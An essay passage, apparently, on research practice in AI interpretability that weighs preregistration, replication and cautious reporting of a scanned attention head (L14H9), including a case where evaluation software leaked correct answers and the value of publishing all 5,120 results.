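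Horton and colleagues' argument is reasonable for a single named head. If a program can grade the answers, anyone can test L14H9 on new questions, and a few independent tests would be more convincing than a preregistered plan. Preregistration is more valuable when experts have to label the answers or when the analysis involves many choices.

Preregistering and repeating an experiment may not reveal a faulty measurement, such as the one Huang found in existing code. Xu and Chen describe an earlier project in which a gain in a model's performance held up on new data. They later found that their software had included the correct answers in its conversation with the model in every run. When they deliberately added faults to their software, the distorted result replicated in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate.

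### Whether caution buries useful leads

Rothman's argument that researchers should explore uncertain leads could also be an objection to cautious reporting. Readers who learn that noise often produces a result as large as L14H9's may ignore the head, and the researcher may decide not to publish at all, so a real signal might never be discovered.

Vaccaro answers a similar objection by saying that researchers can still report surprises if they label them exploratory. A surprise that later passes a registered test is more credible than one that the researcher seemed to have predicted all along. That added credibility helps researchers who complete the follow-up, but a cautious pilot may still get less attention than a confident one. Vaccaro suggests that conferences and journals offset this with badges or separate tracks for preregistered studies.

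Cautious reports also help readers decide which findings to follow up. A head with a shuffled-label p-value of 0.03 is a better candidate than one with 0.31, but readers couldn't tell them apart if both were reported in the style of the overclaiming sentence.

The file of all 5,120 results also lets another researcher who scans the same model on different questions compare the two scans. If the statistics are independent and carry no signal, the top result of one scan has only a 0.2% chance of being in the top ten of the other. A match would be much stronger evidence than either scan alone, unless something like answer length affected both.

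Without that file, the overclaiming sentence could cause readers to miss more leads than the cautious paragraph would. Even a head with a true effect size of d = 1 usually doesn't rank first in a scan of 40 answers, so a paper that reports only the top head would probably leave out the head with the real effect.
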